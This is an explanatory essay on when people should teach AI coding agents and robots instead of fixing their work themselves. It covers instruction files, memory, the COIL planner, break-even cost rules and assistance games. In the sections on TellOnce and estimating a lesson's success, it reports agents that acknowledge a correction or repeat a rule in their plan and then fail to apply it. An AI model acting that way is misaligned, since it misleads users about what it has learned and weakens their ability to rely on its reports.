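# When a Human Has Reason to Teach an AI Instead of Working Around It

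## What it means to teach an AI, and what the alternatives are

Teaching an AI system means doing something now so that the system behaves differently later. A factory worker teaches a robot arm by guiding it through a movement. A programmer teaches a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands, by writing down a rule for it to read. Either of them could have spent the same time getting the job done. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have tried to work out when teaching is the right choice and how the machine should interpret what people show it. The machine in these studies is called the assistant, or learner. A lesson is anything a person does at least partly to change the assistant's later behaviour.

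### A file in the wrong folder

Suppose a programmer is building a web service with a coding agent. The project keeps its API handlers, the pieces of code that answer requests from other programs, in one folder, but the agent keeps putting new ones in a different folder. The programmer can move the misplaced file, write the next handler herself, tell the agent in the current conversation where handlers go, or add a line to the project's instruction file, a plain text file that the agent reads whenever it starts work. *How Claude remembers your project*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, uses the same example. It recommends naming the folder where API handlers live instead of vaguely asking the agent to keep files organized.

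If the programmer moves the file or writes the next handler by hand, she is working around the agent. She gets the result she wants but leaves the agent as it was. Speaking up and writing the line both teach the agent. A remark in the conversation is a passing correction that lasts for the rest of the session at most, while the written line is a lasting lesson because every later session starts with it.

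People mix these responses. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues, 2025), 42 people directed a "trainee robot", played by a professional actor, as it sorted twelve garments into four baskets. For 26 of the participants, the actor made deliberate mistakes on six garments. Participants repeated themselves, spoke louder and explained what had gone wrong. When the robot threw a garment at one participant, they replied, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". Another gave up on instructing the robot and picked the garment up. That was the last garment, so teaching the robot could no longer improve its sorting, though the participant may just have lost patience. Participants also reacted less strongly as the errors mounted, perhaps out of resignation. The setup favoured teaching, since the researchers had introduced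 the robot as one still learning the job.

In records of ordinary work, people work around the AI more often. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged 118 failures by AI agents in a personal repository, nearly all within six weeks. In 57 cases, the remedy was only to correct the damaged document. Another 23 led to a new or altered written rule, and 38 to executable code, such as a script that blocks a bad change. The repository's owner had a policy of turning every repeatable mistake into a rule or a check, so people without such a policy presumably teach less.

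The blocking scripts are a borderline case. Our programmer could install a check that rejects any change with a handler in the wrong folder. Like a lesson, the check would secure the right result in future, but it would work whether or not the agent had learned anything. Anthropic calls this kind of script a hook and recommends it for anything that must happen at a fixed point every time.

### A definition from biology

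Biologists have also had to decide what counts as teaching. Young animals learn a great deal by watching adults go about their business, and if all of that counted, the word would mean very little. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, proposed a test with three parts. The knowledgeable animal must change its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer. It must be worse off for doing so, or at least gain no immediate benefit. As a result, the observer must learn something sooner or more easily than it otherwise would. Certain ants pass this test. An ant that knows the way to food travels about four times slower when leading a follower there than it would alone.

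Moving the misplaced file isn't teaching by this definition, because the programmer would do it even if no agent existed, and she benefits immediately. Writing the line is teaching if the agent learns from it, since it does nothing for today's file and she might have no reason to write it without an agent to read it. The requirement that teaching involve an immediate sacrifice makes the definition useful here, because a person who benefits at once from an action needs no further reason to do it. Deciding whether to teach is difficult only when the lesson requires a sacrifice now and any benefit comes later.

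Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching needs two changes here. First, it should require a purpose. They did not require the teacher to intend anything or to have any idea of the pupil's mind, but *The cultural evolution of teaching* explains that many psychologists use the word only for behaviour that aims to help another learn. Someone deciding whether to teach an AI does have such an aim. Second, the definition should not require success, because the programmer cannot know beforehand whether the agent will learn, and a failed lesson takes her just as much effort.

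Critics have called the cost condition too strict. National Geographic's *Are we the teachable species?* gives the example of a father who loses a minute or two by showing his son how to make a bow, which hardly looks like a cost. But a minute can be a lot for an AI user. If moving a file takes ten seconds, a one-minute lesson has to prevent several misplaced files before it saves any time, and users don't have to assume that it will.

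Teaching is rare among animals, and *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* reports the theory that natural selection favours it only where the long-term benefits outweigh the disadvantages and the learner has no other way to learn. A coding agent can often learn in other ways. It can list the folders to see where the existing handlers are, and Claude Code has a command that surveys a project and drafts an instruction file from the conventions it finds. Teaching is therefore most useful for what the agent would not discover alone.

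### When a lesson has a point

A lesson is worth giving only if the assistant changes in response, keeps the change, meets the situation again, and then acts differently from how it would have acted without the lesson.

Current coding agents do follow written instructions, sometimes even when the existing code contradicts them. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code followed another. For each kind of convention, some projects swapped which option the file prescribed and which the code used, so an agent's own habits could not explain a strong tendency to follow either the file or the code. When two agents added features, 90.1% of their choices followed the instruction file. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and mostly followed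 the file anyway. If our programmer's team later renames the handlers folder but forgets to update the instruction file, the agent will probably keep using the old name. Adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code precedence over documentation largely fixed the problem, raising the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

The programmer has to judge whether the situation will recur, and the usual advice is to wait for some evidence that it will. Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a procedure that adds a rule only for a class of mistakes that could happen elsewhere, never for a one-off typo. A handler in the wrong folder qualifies if the programmer expects to need more handlers, but if she doesn't, she should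 move the file herself.

Acting differently is harder to secure than it sounds, because an assistant can have a lesson in front of it and still not follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, took 19 tasks from the records of one person's work with coding agents, removed that person's known preferences from the task descriptions, and checked whether six models respected them:

| What the agent had to go on | Preference checks satisfied |
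|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the person's rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with checks on the agent's behaviour | 70.1% |

The first row shows that agents satisfied almost a third of the preferences with no lesson, so the written rules account for about 23 of the 55 percentage points. In many of the remaining failures, the agent acknowledged the rule or repeated it in its plan, then finished the job without applying it.

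These rates are well below the 90.1% that Xu and Wu measured. The most likely reason is that Xu and Wu tested conventions an agent applies while writing a particular piece of code, whereas the preferences in *TellOnce* included duties such as cleaning up afterwards, which an agent can forget during a long job. A rule about where to put a file resembles a coding convention, so our programmer can be fairly hopeful that the agent will follow it.

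A lesson can also fail to make a difference because the assistant no longer needs it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures with and without their later fixes. On a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the failure did not happen even without the fix. The result is only suggestive, since the test used one repository and three runs per condition. In general, though, a lesson is only as valuable as the improvement it produces, and a better model can reduce that improvement to zero.

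### Where a lesson can be kept

The current conversation is the least durable place for an instruction. Each Claude Code session starts fresh, so a remark about folders made on Monday is gone from a new session on Tuesday. The remark may be lost even during Monday's session, because the software condenses long conversations, a step called compaction, and Anthropic warns that instructions given only in conversation can disappear at that point. After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so a line written there survives.

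Instruction files last until somebody edits them. Claude Code loads its file, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a similar file, AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex reads the file once per run, before doing any work, so a line added during a run takes effect in the next one. The programmer can put her rule in a personal file that covers all her projects, or in one that covers a single project or folder. A project file also reaches her colleagues' agents when they share the code, so her colleagues benefit from the rule too. Space is limited. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB by default, and Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because agents follow long files less reliably.

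Some assistants write the notes themselves. Claude Code's automatic memory records what it gathers from a user's corrections, but the notes stay on one machine, so a colleague's agent can't use them. OpenAI's ChatGPT keeps "saved memories" until the user deletes them, while the details it draws from past chats can change over time. Here too, the assistant may not follow what it has stored. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which ChatGPT's adherence to remembered preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

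The deepest place to store a lesson is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every user of the model shares them, so they suit lessons that hold for nearly everyone. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model Composer on users' responses. Cursor pools billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real sessions, converts users' reactions into a training signal, and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. One programmer's correction is a tiny part of that data. A correction about where one project keeps its handlers would also generalise badly, because other projects keep theirs elsewhere, and Cursor is still only exploring versions of the model for particular organisations.

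Users have some say over whether their words go into training. If a consumer user agrees, Anthropic may train on new chats and coding sessions and keeps them for five years; otherwise it keeps them for 30 days. OpenAI has a comparable setting for ChatGPT. These retention periods apply to the company's record of a lesson, not to how long the lesson affects the model. The user cannot check that effect by reading the model's weights, as she could read a line of text.

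### What the assistant learns

Researchers usually describe what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to outcomes the person wants more. Our programmer's reward function gives a higher score to a handler in the right folder, and perhaps a lower one to an agent that interrupts her with questions. The assistant starts out with, at best, a belief about this function, meaning a set of probabilities over the reward functions she might have.

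Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis makes the observation, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the agent starts with a 30% probability that the programmer wants all handlers in the handlers folder and a 70% probability that she does not mind. She then moves a stray file there. Suppose someone who cared would do this 80% of the time, and someone who did not mind would do it 10% of the time for some unrelated reason. The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the new probability that she cares is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%. A second such move raises it to 96%. An explicit instruction can raise it as much in one step, because a person who did not mind would hardly ever write one. This arithmetic describes an ideal learner, and coding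 agents do not keep such a table of probabilities.

Lessons come in four kinds, and each supplies this sort of evidence. In a demonstration, the person performs the task while the assistant observes. In a correction, she changes or objects to what the assistant did. In a rating, she scores an output or chooses one output over another. In an explanation, she states what she wants or why. The line in the instruction file is an explanation. Moving the file is a correction if she does it partly so that the agent will notice, and otherwise it is a workaround. The assistant can still learn from a workaround, as when a company trains its model on whatever its users do.

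Inferring a reward function from what a person does is called inverse reinforcement learning. (Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behaviour that scores well.) Many reward functions can usually fit the same behaviour. The programmer may have moved the file because handlers belong in that folder, or because she wanted it next to another file she was editing. The classical method also assumes that the person is simply doing the task as well as possible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this rules out much useful teaching. To teach a robot to get coffee, it is better to explain the steps and show where the spare supplies are, even if the cup takes longer, than to make one efficiently while the robot watches. In their model, the human and the robot share one payoff, and only the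 human knows the reward function. The human then has a reason to make the slower cup, because every later cup that the robot makes well adds to their shared payoff.

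## Working out whether a lesson will repay its cost

The slower cup of coffee is worth making if the robot later makes enough good ones. The number needed depends on how much effort the lesson takes, how much effort each later cup saves, and the chance that the robot learns anything. Robotics researchers have built planners that weigh these quantities, and a simplified version of their models can be written on one line.

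### The break-even rule

Suppose a person faces a series of similar tasks. Doing one herself takes effort h, measured in minutes or any other unit. Letting the assistant do one takes effort r, including the time she spends checking the result. A lesson takes effort t and works with probability λ. If it works, the assistant can handle N tasks, including the present one, where N is the lesson's coverage.

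If she never teaches, she does every task herself at a total cost of Nh. If she teaches, she pays t at once. With probability λ the assistant then does all the tasks for Nr, and with probability 1 − λ the lesson fails and she does them all herself anyway. Her expected cost is

t + λNr + (1 − λ)Nh.

Teaching pays when this comes to less than Nh. Subtracting (1 − λ)Nh from both sides and rearranging gives

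**λN(h − r) > t.**

Each task that the assistant does in her place saves her h − r, and she can expect to hand over λN tasks. The lesson is worth giving if the expected total saving, λN(h − r), exceeds its cost.

For numbers we can turn to Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, who tested a planner called COIL (Cost-Optimal Interactive Learning) on simulated people with fixed costs. A task cost the person 80 to do and 10 to leave to the robot, so each task handed over saved 70. A lesson cost 50 for an experienced teacher, 100 for someone who finds teaching a little harder than the job itself, and 200 for a novice. With those costs, the rule gives the smallest coverage at which a lesson pays:

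| Lesson cost | Lesson certain to work (λ = 1) | Lesson works half the time (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 task | 2 tasks |
| 100 | 2 tasks | 3 tasks |
| 200 | 3 tasks | 6 tasks |

The experienced teacher should teach even for a single task, because a lesson and one robot execution together cost 60. The novice needs at least three tasks to justify a lesson, or six if the lesson has only a 50% chance of working.

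The published models are more complicated than this rule, which assumes that the person finds out immediately and without effort whether the lesson worked. The rule also treats all the tasks as equally burdensome and applies to one lesson at a time.

### What moves the answer

Checking the robot's work can cancel what a lesson saves. If the person has to inspect everything the robot does, raising r from 10 to 60, each task saves her only 20. The novice's lesson then takes 11 tasks to recoup, even when it is certain to work. If checking takes as long as doing the job, no lesson can save her time.

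The usual alternative to teaching a coding agent is to let it work and then fix its mistakes. A lesson therefore saves a repair only when it prevents a mistake the agent would otherwise have made. Suppose the programmer whose agent misplaces API handlers needs ten seconds to move a file and a minute to write a good instruction. If the agent always chose the wrong folder before and now chooses the right one 90% of the time, roughly the rate at which Xu and Wu's agents followed their instruction files, she saves an average of nine seconds per handler and recovers the minute by the seventh. But if the instruction helps only as much as written rules did on average in *TellOnce*, a gain of 23.4 percentage points, she saves about 2.3 seconds per handler and needs 26 handlers to recover it.

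Where the assistant keeps a lesson can matter as much as what the lesson contains. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks with no further corrections. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol violated the users' preferences in every check when it had no memory, in 93.0% of checks with a general-purpose memory system, and in 39.2% with the researchers' own system, which turns corrections into rules and checks the agent's work against them. If a lesson takes a minute and each repair takes ten seconds, a user would need 86 occasions to recover the time spent teaching with the general-purpose memory, and ten with the rule-checking system.

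A failed lesson can be worth repeating. *ZORO* (2026) tested a tool that adds a programmer's rules to a coding agent's plan and displays evidence that the agent has followed them. Its 12 participants reused 56 rules across two tasks. The agent applied 43 of them correctly in the first task. Participants reworded the other 13, and 12 of those worked in the second. These numbers are small, and the second task may have been easier, but participants evidently learned from the failures what their wording had left out. If every attempt has the same independent chance λ of working, a teacher who repeats the lesson until it succeeds spends t/λ on average, which gives the same break-even rule. Repeating the lesson is a bad policy if the assistant cannot learn it at all.

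So far a failed lesson has cost only the effort of giving it. A badly taught assistant can also do damage. Suppose that after the lesson it botches each task with probability 1 − λ, and that each botched task costs an extra e, including the work of putting it right. If the person keeps using the assistant regardless, teaching pays when

N[(h − r) − (1 − λ)e] > t.

For the novice whose lesson works half the time, an error cost of 100 cuts the saving per task from 35 to 20 and raises the break-even point from six tasks to 11. With an error cost of 150, the bracket is negative, so every additional task adds to the loss and high coverage becomes a reason against teaching. The person can limit the damage by withdrawing the assistant after its first mistake, if she notices it.

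### How COIL chooses

COIL plans for a robot that works through a known sequence of objects, putting each one where a person wants it. For each object, the robot can use a skill it already has (cost 10), request a lesson in a new skill, ask about the person's preference, such as which bin the object belongs in (cost 20), or leave the task to the person (cost 80). Failing to carry out a skill adds a penalty of 100, and so does putting the object in the wrong place.

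The planner treats this as a facility location problem, a standard problem in operations research. In a typical example, a company chooses where to open warehouses so that it can serve every customer at the lowest total cost. Each warehouse has a fixed opening cost, and serving each customer from it costs something more. In COIL, the tasks are the customers. A lesson is like a warehouse that is expensive to open but can then serve every later task of a similar kind, each at the cost of a robot execution plus an allowance for likely failures. Having the person do a task is like opening a warehouse that costs 80 and serves one customer. A skill the robot already has costs nothing to open.

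Suppose the sequence is a mug, a lemon, a mug, a can and a mug, that a lesson costs 100, and that the robot knows where everything goes. A lesson on the first mug plus three executions costs 130, against 240 for doing the mugs by hand. For either the lemon or the can, a lesson and one execution would cost 110, against 80 by hand. The lowest-cost plan is to teach the mugs and leave the lemon and the can to the person, for a total of 290. Doing everything by hand costs 400, and teaching everything costs 350.

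The break-even rule gives the same answers here, because a lesson about mugs doesn't help with lemons. Planning matters more when lessons overlap, because a lesson's savings should include only the tasks that no other lesson already covers. Suppose each lesson costs 200, and one covers tasks one to four while another covers tasks three to six. Each looks worthwhile alone, since four tasks save 280. But after the first lesson, the second adds only two tasks, which save 140, less than the lesson costs.

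Finding the best plan becomes slow for long sequences, so COIL approximates it by repeatedly opening the facility with the lowest cost per task served. The mug lesson costs about 43 per mug, well under 80. For a single lesson that is sure to work, this comparison is equivalent to the break-even rule, t/N + r < h. COIL carries out the first step of its plan, then plans again using what it has learned.

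COIL learns how teachable the task is by estimating λ as α/(α + β), where α and β start at values that express an initial guess. Each successful lesson adds one to α and each failed lesson adds one to β. If both start at 1, the estimate is 1/2 at first, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. COIL assigns a cost of 100 to a failed execution, so the stricter rule applies with e = 100, and the expected saving per task is 70 − 100(1 − λ). At the initial estimate, a lesson with a cost of 100 needs six tasks to repay it. After one failure, it needs 31. After two, the saving is negative and the planner stops requesting lessons on mugs, however many are still to come.

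To decide whether to ask about a preference, COIL compares the cost of its best plan under its current beliefs with the average cost of its best plans under each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. The robot asks if that average plus 20, the cost of asking, is no more than the cost of its current plan. Suppose it can already handle bottles, four are coming, and two bins are equally likely to be right. Guessing has an expected cost of 60 per bottle (10 for execution plus half the wrong-bin penalty of 100), or 240 in all. Asking costs 20 and the four executions cost 40, for a total of 60. But if the person is going to put away a one-off object herself, the answer would not change the plan, and asking would only add 20 to the cost.

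### What COIL saved

Vats, Zhao and colleagues compared COIL with three other planners. C-ADL, adapted from an earlier planner by some of the same researchers, accounts for the future value of lessons but asks about a preference whenever its confidence is below 80%. IG favours the question or lesson with the greatest expected information gain after subtracting cost. CBA asks for instruction whenever it is uncertain.

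The first test was a simulated grid with 15 objects to deliver, the second a simulated robot arm with 30 objects to put away, and the third a physical arm sorting 20 objects from a conveyor. Doing a task by hand cost 80 in the first two tests and 50 in the third. The table gives average total costs. The "by hand" column multiplies the number of objects by the cost of doing one by hand, which gives the total if the person never taught or asked for anything.

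| Test | Lesson cost | By hand | COIL | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 50 | 1,200 | 631 | 631 (all three) |
| Grid | 100 | 1,200 | 840 | 893 (C-ADL) |
| Grid | 200 | 1,200 | 1,158 | 1,200 (C-ADL) |
| Simulated arm | 50 | 2,400 | 1,519 | 1,705 (C-ADL) |
| Simulated arm | 100 | 2,400 | 1,722 | 1,990 (C-ADL) |
| Simulated arm | 200 | 2,400 | 2,099 | 2,528 (IG) |
| Conveyor, four runs | 100 | 1,000 | 870 | 1,075 (C-ADL) |

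Vats and colleagues report cost reductions of 12–20% on the simulated arm and 23% on the conveyor, measured as a share of COIL's own cost. Reductions are usually measured against the higher, original figure, which here is the other planner's cost. Calculated that way, they are 11–17% and 19%.

On the grid, the planners tied when a lesson cost 50. A lesson, a preference question and one execution then cost 50 + 20 + 10 = 80, the same as doing the task by hand, so teaching made no difference for an object that appeared only once. At a lesson cost of 100, COIL and C-ADL gave almost the same number of lessons, about four per sequence. COIL's total cost was lower because it asked 4.1 preference questions to C-ADL's 6.9, skipping objects that the person was going to handle. At 200, COIL's lead over C-ADL was not statistically significant, and both did little better than a person who never taught.

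By design, the simulated arm's gripper was too narrow for the mugs, so lessons on them always failed. A version of COIL that always assumed lessons would work had costs of 1,630, 1,940 and 2,495 at the three lesson prices. Estimating λ therefore reduced the cost by between 7% and 16%, a large part of COIL's advantage over the other planners.

In a fifth run of the conveyor experiment, the robot unexpectedly failed to learn to pick up a white mug, perhaps because the mug's shiny surface interfered with the camera. COIL gave up after one lesson and left the mugs to the human, while C-ADL kept requesting lessons. Even so, COIL's cost for that run was 1,280, more than the 1,000 for doing everything by hand. COIL's cost averaged 952 over all five runs, so the planner that handled lessons best saved about 5% compared with never teaching.

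These costs are assumptions, since nobody measured a person's effort. The people in the simulations were also simulated, and a pretrained model supplied the demonstrations in the conveyor task. The experiments are good evidence that planning ahead and giving up on hopeless lessons beat the alternatives under the assumed costs. Whether teaching a real robot saves a worker any time depends on the actual costs in that workplace. COIL also requires the whole sequence of tasks in advance and assumes that preferences never change.

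### Earlier planners

*Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, 2022) introduced the planner that C-ADL builds on. That planner, Act, Delegate or Learn, was named after the robot's three choices for each task and had no preference questions. It assigned a penalty of 100 to each task the human did, 100 to each robot failure, 10 to each robot execution and 200 to each demonstration. A demonstration also completed the current task, so if the robot never failed afterwards, teaching it gave a lower total penalty than delegating every task once there were at least three tasks.

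Their main addition was a way to predict coverage before anyone teaches. They trained a classifier to predict whether a robot taught one task could do another. Its training data came from a simulation, which could be crude because it only had to capture which tasks resemble each other. For pressing Lego parts onto a base plate, the simulation ignored physics and used a picture of each part to work out how many taps would cover it, and where.

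Act, Delegate or Learn had the lowest total cost on ten sets of ten Lego tasks with a real robot. A planner that compared only immediate costs never requested a demonstration, because the demonstration's cost of 200 was higher than the cost of trying and failing. Another planner requested demonstrations whenever it lacked confidence, and it collected too many because it ignored whether they would be useful later. In a separate simulation of inserting blocks into slots, the advantage of Act, Delegate or Learn shrank as the robot started with more skills. A robot that started with eight skills could already do most of the tasks, so it had little left to learn.

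In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020), the system chose between a human operator and the robot's own controller before each attempt at a task, without considering how many future cases a lesson would cover. Using the operator carried a penalty of 1. Using the controller carried no penalty if it succeeded and a penalty of 5 if it failed and somebody had to rescue the robot. The robot should therefore act alone when its chance of success is above 80%. The system added a bonus for uncertainty to its estimate of that chance, so that the robot would sometimes try things it had little experience of. The robot learned from every episode that the operator took over, so the lessons were a by-product of completing tasks.

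The operator gave more demonstrations when failures had a higher cost. Over 1,200 simulated attempts to push a block, the operator took over 281 times when a failure cost 3, 332 times when it cost 5 and 421 times when it cost 7. Rigter's operator prevented failures by doing the task, and the robot learned from this without extra work from the operator. The earlier result, that high error costs make teaching less attractive, comes from the break-even rule, where the person spends effort on a lesson and then risks the mistakes of an assistant that may not have learned it. High error costs favour human control in both cases, but they favour teaching only where human control also teaches the assistant.

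Rigter and colleagues also tested the timing of demonstrations, using a real robot that made 400 attempts to drive through a partly closed door. The total cost was 442 when the system chose when to receive 142 demonstrations, and 517 when the operator gave all 142 at the start. These totals imply 60 and 75 failures respectively, in a single run of each method. In an easier simulated navigation task, giving 130 demonstrations at the start had a slightly lower total cost than the best version of their method, so a simple skill may be worth teaching all at once.

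Rules of this kind depend on estimates that a person must supply or the system must learn. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the decision to ask directly, for a robot exploring under human supervision. In simulation, the trained policy did better than fixed thresholds. With real people, it improved exploration and reduced their workload. They trusted the threshold alerts slightly more, though, probably because those came at obvious moments, such as when the robot stopped. The robot asked for immediate help, so the study doesn't show whether the same approach would work for lessons.

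### Automating a task instead of doing it by hand

Computer users faced much the same choice long before they had assistants to teach. In *First Steps in Programming*, Blackwell (2002) asked why people sometimes write a macro or program a video recorder and sometimes do the job by hand. His answer, the attention investment model, measures everything in units of concentration. A user invests attention now in the hope of a pay-off, the attention saved later. The risk is the chance that the attempt brings no pay-off or creates extra work. In the terms used above, the investment is t, the pay-off is N(h − r), and the risk combines 1 − λ with the cost of errors.

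Blackwell's worked example is a document in which the same misspelling keeps appearing. The user can read through and correct each one, which is tedious but safe because she sees every change. Or she can use search and replace, which takes more thought and may alter the wrong words or miss a variant. She doesn't know how many misspellings there are, so in the simulation she begins by looking over the text and the scrollbar to judge how long the document is. If it seems short, she corrects it by hand.

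The robot planners leave out the effort of that first look. Blackwell calls it prospecting, and he also counts the effort of thinking about the decision. If a repair takes ten seconds, spending half a minute wondering whether to write a rule takes as long as three repairs. A crude habit, such as Anthropic's advice to add an instruction when the same mistake happens a second time, may work better than a careful calculation simply because it is quicker.

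The model also explains why some people never automate anything. If past experience makes an option look very demanding or risky, the simulated user drops it without working out the details. Someone who doubts that the timer will work may stay up late to press "record", so she never finds out whether it would have. A person whose first few instructions to a coding agent had no effect could end up in the same position. Blackwell's simulation reproduced a range of observed behaviour without assuming that some users cannot program, but he tested it only on the spelling task.

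### Guessing how often and how well

COIL receives its list of tasks in advance, but people have to guess which tasks will come up. In *Investment of Attention as an Analytic Approach to Cognitive Dimensions*, Blackwell and Green (1999) describe how one of them started to dial a number on an unfamiliar telephone, then stopped to wonder whether he would call it from there often enough to justify learning how to store it. Their simulation assumes that people give too much weight to small risks of serious loss and, to a lesser degree, to the prospect of large gains. They took these biases from Kahneman and Tversky's work on decisions under risk and did not measure them in people deciding whether to automate. If such people do have these biases, they will teach too little where a badly taught assistant could do real harm.

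A person who cannot estimate N can still limit her regret. She can do the task by hand until doing it once more would bring her total missed savings to at least the cost of the lesson, and then teach. If teaching saves 70 per task and the lesson costs 200, she does two tasks by hand and teaches at the third. If there are only one or two tasks, she has made the best choice. In the worst case, the third task is the last, and her missed savings of 140 plus the lesson's 200 come to 340, compared with 200 if she had taught at the start. Her total is always less than twice what it would have been had she known N. This guarantee holds only if the lesson is sure to work, but waiting for some repetition is sensible even if it isn't, because each repetition is evidence that there will be more.

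The chance of success is harder to judge, because an assistant's immediate reaction reveals little about it. The agents in *TellOnce* often acknowledged a correction and then failed to follow it, so a user who takes a polite reply as proof of learning will overestimate λ. Trust in agents also affects the decision. In the *ZORO* study, participants who trusted agents tended to enforce fewer rules than sceptical participants did. Trust can lead users to teach less if they expect the agent to get things right without being told.

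Estimates from a few trials can also swing widely. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimated how willing a person was to help. The estimate fell to 5% after two refusals, then rose to 80% after the robot explained that it could not use scissors and the person agreed to its next two requests. COIL's estimate of λ rests on similarly few observations, and giving up after one or two failures will sometimes mean abandoning a lesson that would have succeeded with better wording.

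### When other people get the benefit

A line in a project's instruction file helps everyone whose agent reads it, but the person who writes it does all the work and weighs that against only her own share of the benefit. Suppose five programmers each have two tasks that a lesson would cover, and the lesson takes 200 units of effort to teach and saves 70 per task. None of them teaches it, because each would save only 140 for herself, even though the five together would save 700. Economists call a lesson like this a public good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and individuals who provide public goods on their own tend to provide too little. Blackwell and Green noticed the same problem in programming, where the benefit of careful work often goes to someone other than the programmer who did it.

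A team can assign the job. *Collective Upkeep* (2024), a theoretical study of goods that need regular contributions from their users, finds that the ideal arrangement asks everyone whose costs are low enough to contribute whenever the good needs repair. For our five programmers, that means giving the job to whoever writes instructions most easily. If the lesson cost her 50, as it does the experienced teacher, her own two tasks would be enough for her to gain from it. The arrangement's weakness is that some members prefer to leave the group.

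Online film recommendations provide evidence about what people do when nobody assigns the job. Users of the site MovieLens teach its recommender by rating films, and each rating improves the recommendations that others receive. Harper, Li and colleagues (2005), in *An Economic Model of User Rating in an Online Recommender System*, modelled how many films a user would choose to rate:

x* = (βγ / (c − f))^(1/(1 − β))

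Here c is the time a rating takes, f is the enjoyment of giving it, γ is how much the user values better recommendations, and β is higher for people with unusual tastes, whose own ratings have more effect on what they see. The formula applies when c is greater than f. It subtracts f from c, so enjoying a rating counts the same as spending less time on it.

Harper and colleagues fitted the model to surveys and records of several hundred users. People who found rating more burdensome rated fewer films, and people who enjoyed it rated more. The value users placed on better recommendations had no statistically significant effect. The researchers had expected that showing users how much their ratings helped others would be especially effective, but they came to think that making rating more enjoyable might work better. Their sample was mostly heavy users, and the model explained 34% of the variation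 in how much people rated.

Comparison with other users also strongly affects how much people contribute. Chen, Harper and colleagues (2009), in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities*, told MovieLens users how many films the median user had rated. Those below the median then gave 530% more ratings a month, and those above it gave 62% fewer. A company that wants more lessons from its users would do better to show the median only to those below it.

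Appreciation may also help. In *Good Question!* (2026), researchers anonymously upvoted questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and the askers then participated more, including by answering other people's questions. An upvote also makes a question more visible and more likely to get an answer, so some askers may have been responding to useful help rather than to appreciation.

The imbalance is greatest for feedback that a company uses to train a model shared by millions. One user's rating has almost no effect on the answers she will get, so under the break-even rule she should not spend even a few seconds on it. Some people give feedback anyway. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a survey in which the most common reason for giving ChatGPT feedback was to contribute to AI development. The rule leaves out this motive, though people's reasons for giving feedback don't show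 how many users never give any.

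## When the human's own actions teach the assistant

The break-even rule treats a lesson as a separate job that takes its own effort. But an assistant that watches a person work can learn from the work itself, so she can teach it by doing the task a little differently. To teach this way, she gives up the extra reward she would have gotten from doing the task in the best way.

She gives a literal demonstration when she does the task as well as she can, as though nobody were learning from it. A pedagogic demonstration is one she chooses because it best shows the observer what she wants, even if she does the task less well. Making the coffee slowly, with a detour to the spare supplies, is pedagogic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a model that can be used to calculate when such a loss is worthwhile.

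### The assistance game

Researchers now usually call the model an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and each sees what the other does. The game has a set of states of the world, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for how the actions change the state. It also has a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each value of θ is at the start, but only the human sees the actual value. At each step both receive the same reward, and both aim for the highest expected total,

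R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards may count for less. The robot has to choose its actions based on what it has seen of the world and of both players' behaviour.

The human has a reason to teach even though the rules don't reward teaching itself. The robot's later actions count towards her total just as her own do, which is also what justified the slower cup of coffee. The robot has a reason to learn because its score depends on a θ it cannot see. An earlier model of assistance treated the person as part of the robot's surroundings, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a model must treat her as a player to capture her incentive to teach.

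The argument assumes the robot has no aims of its own. Economists who study employers and employees usually have to design pay that aligns their interests, but in an assistance game the robot can go wrong only through ignorance. The argument also assumes a single human, and it is weaker if several people with different aims share one robot.

Games in which two players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game therefore reduces to a planning problem for one decision-maker, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ, so the players can play optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

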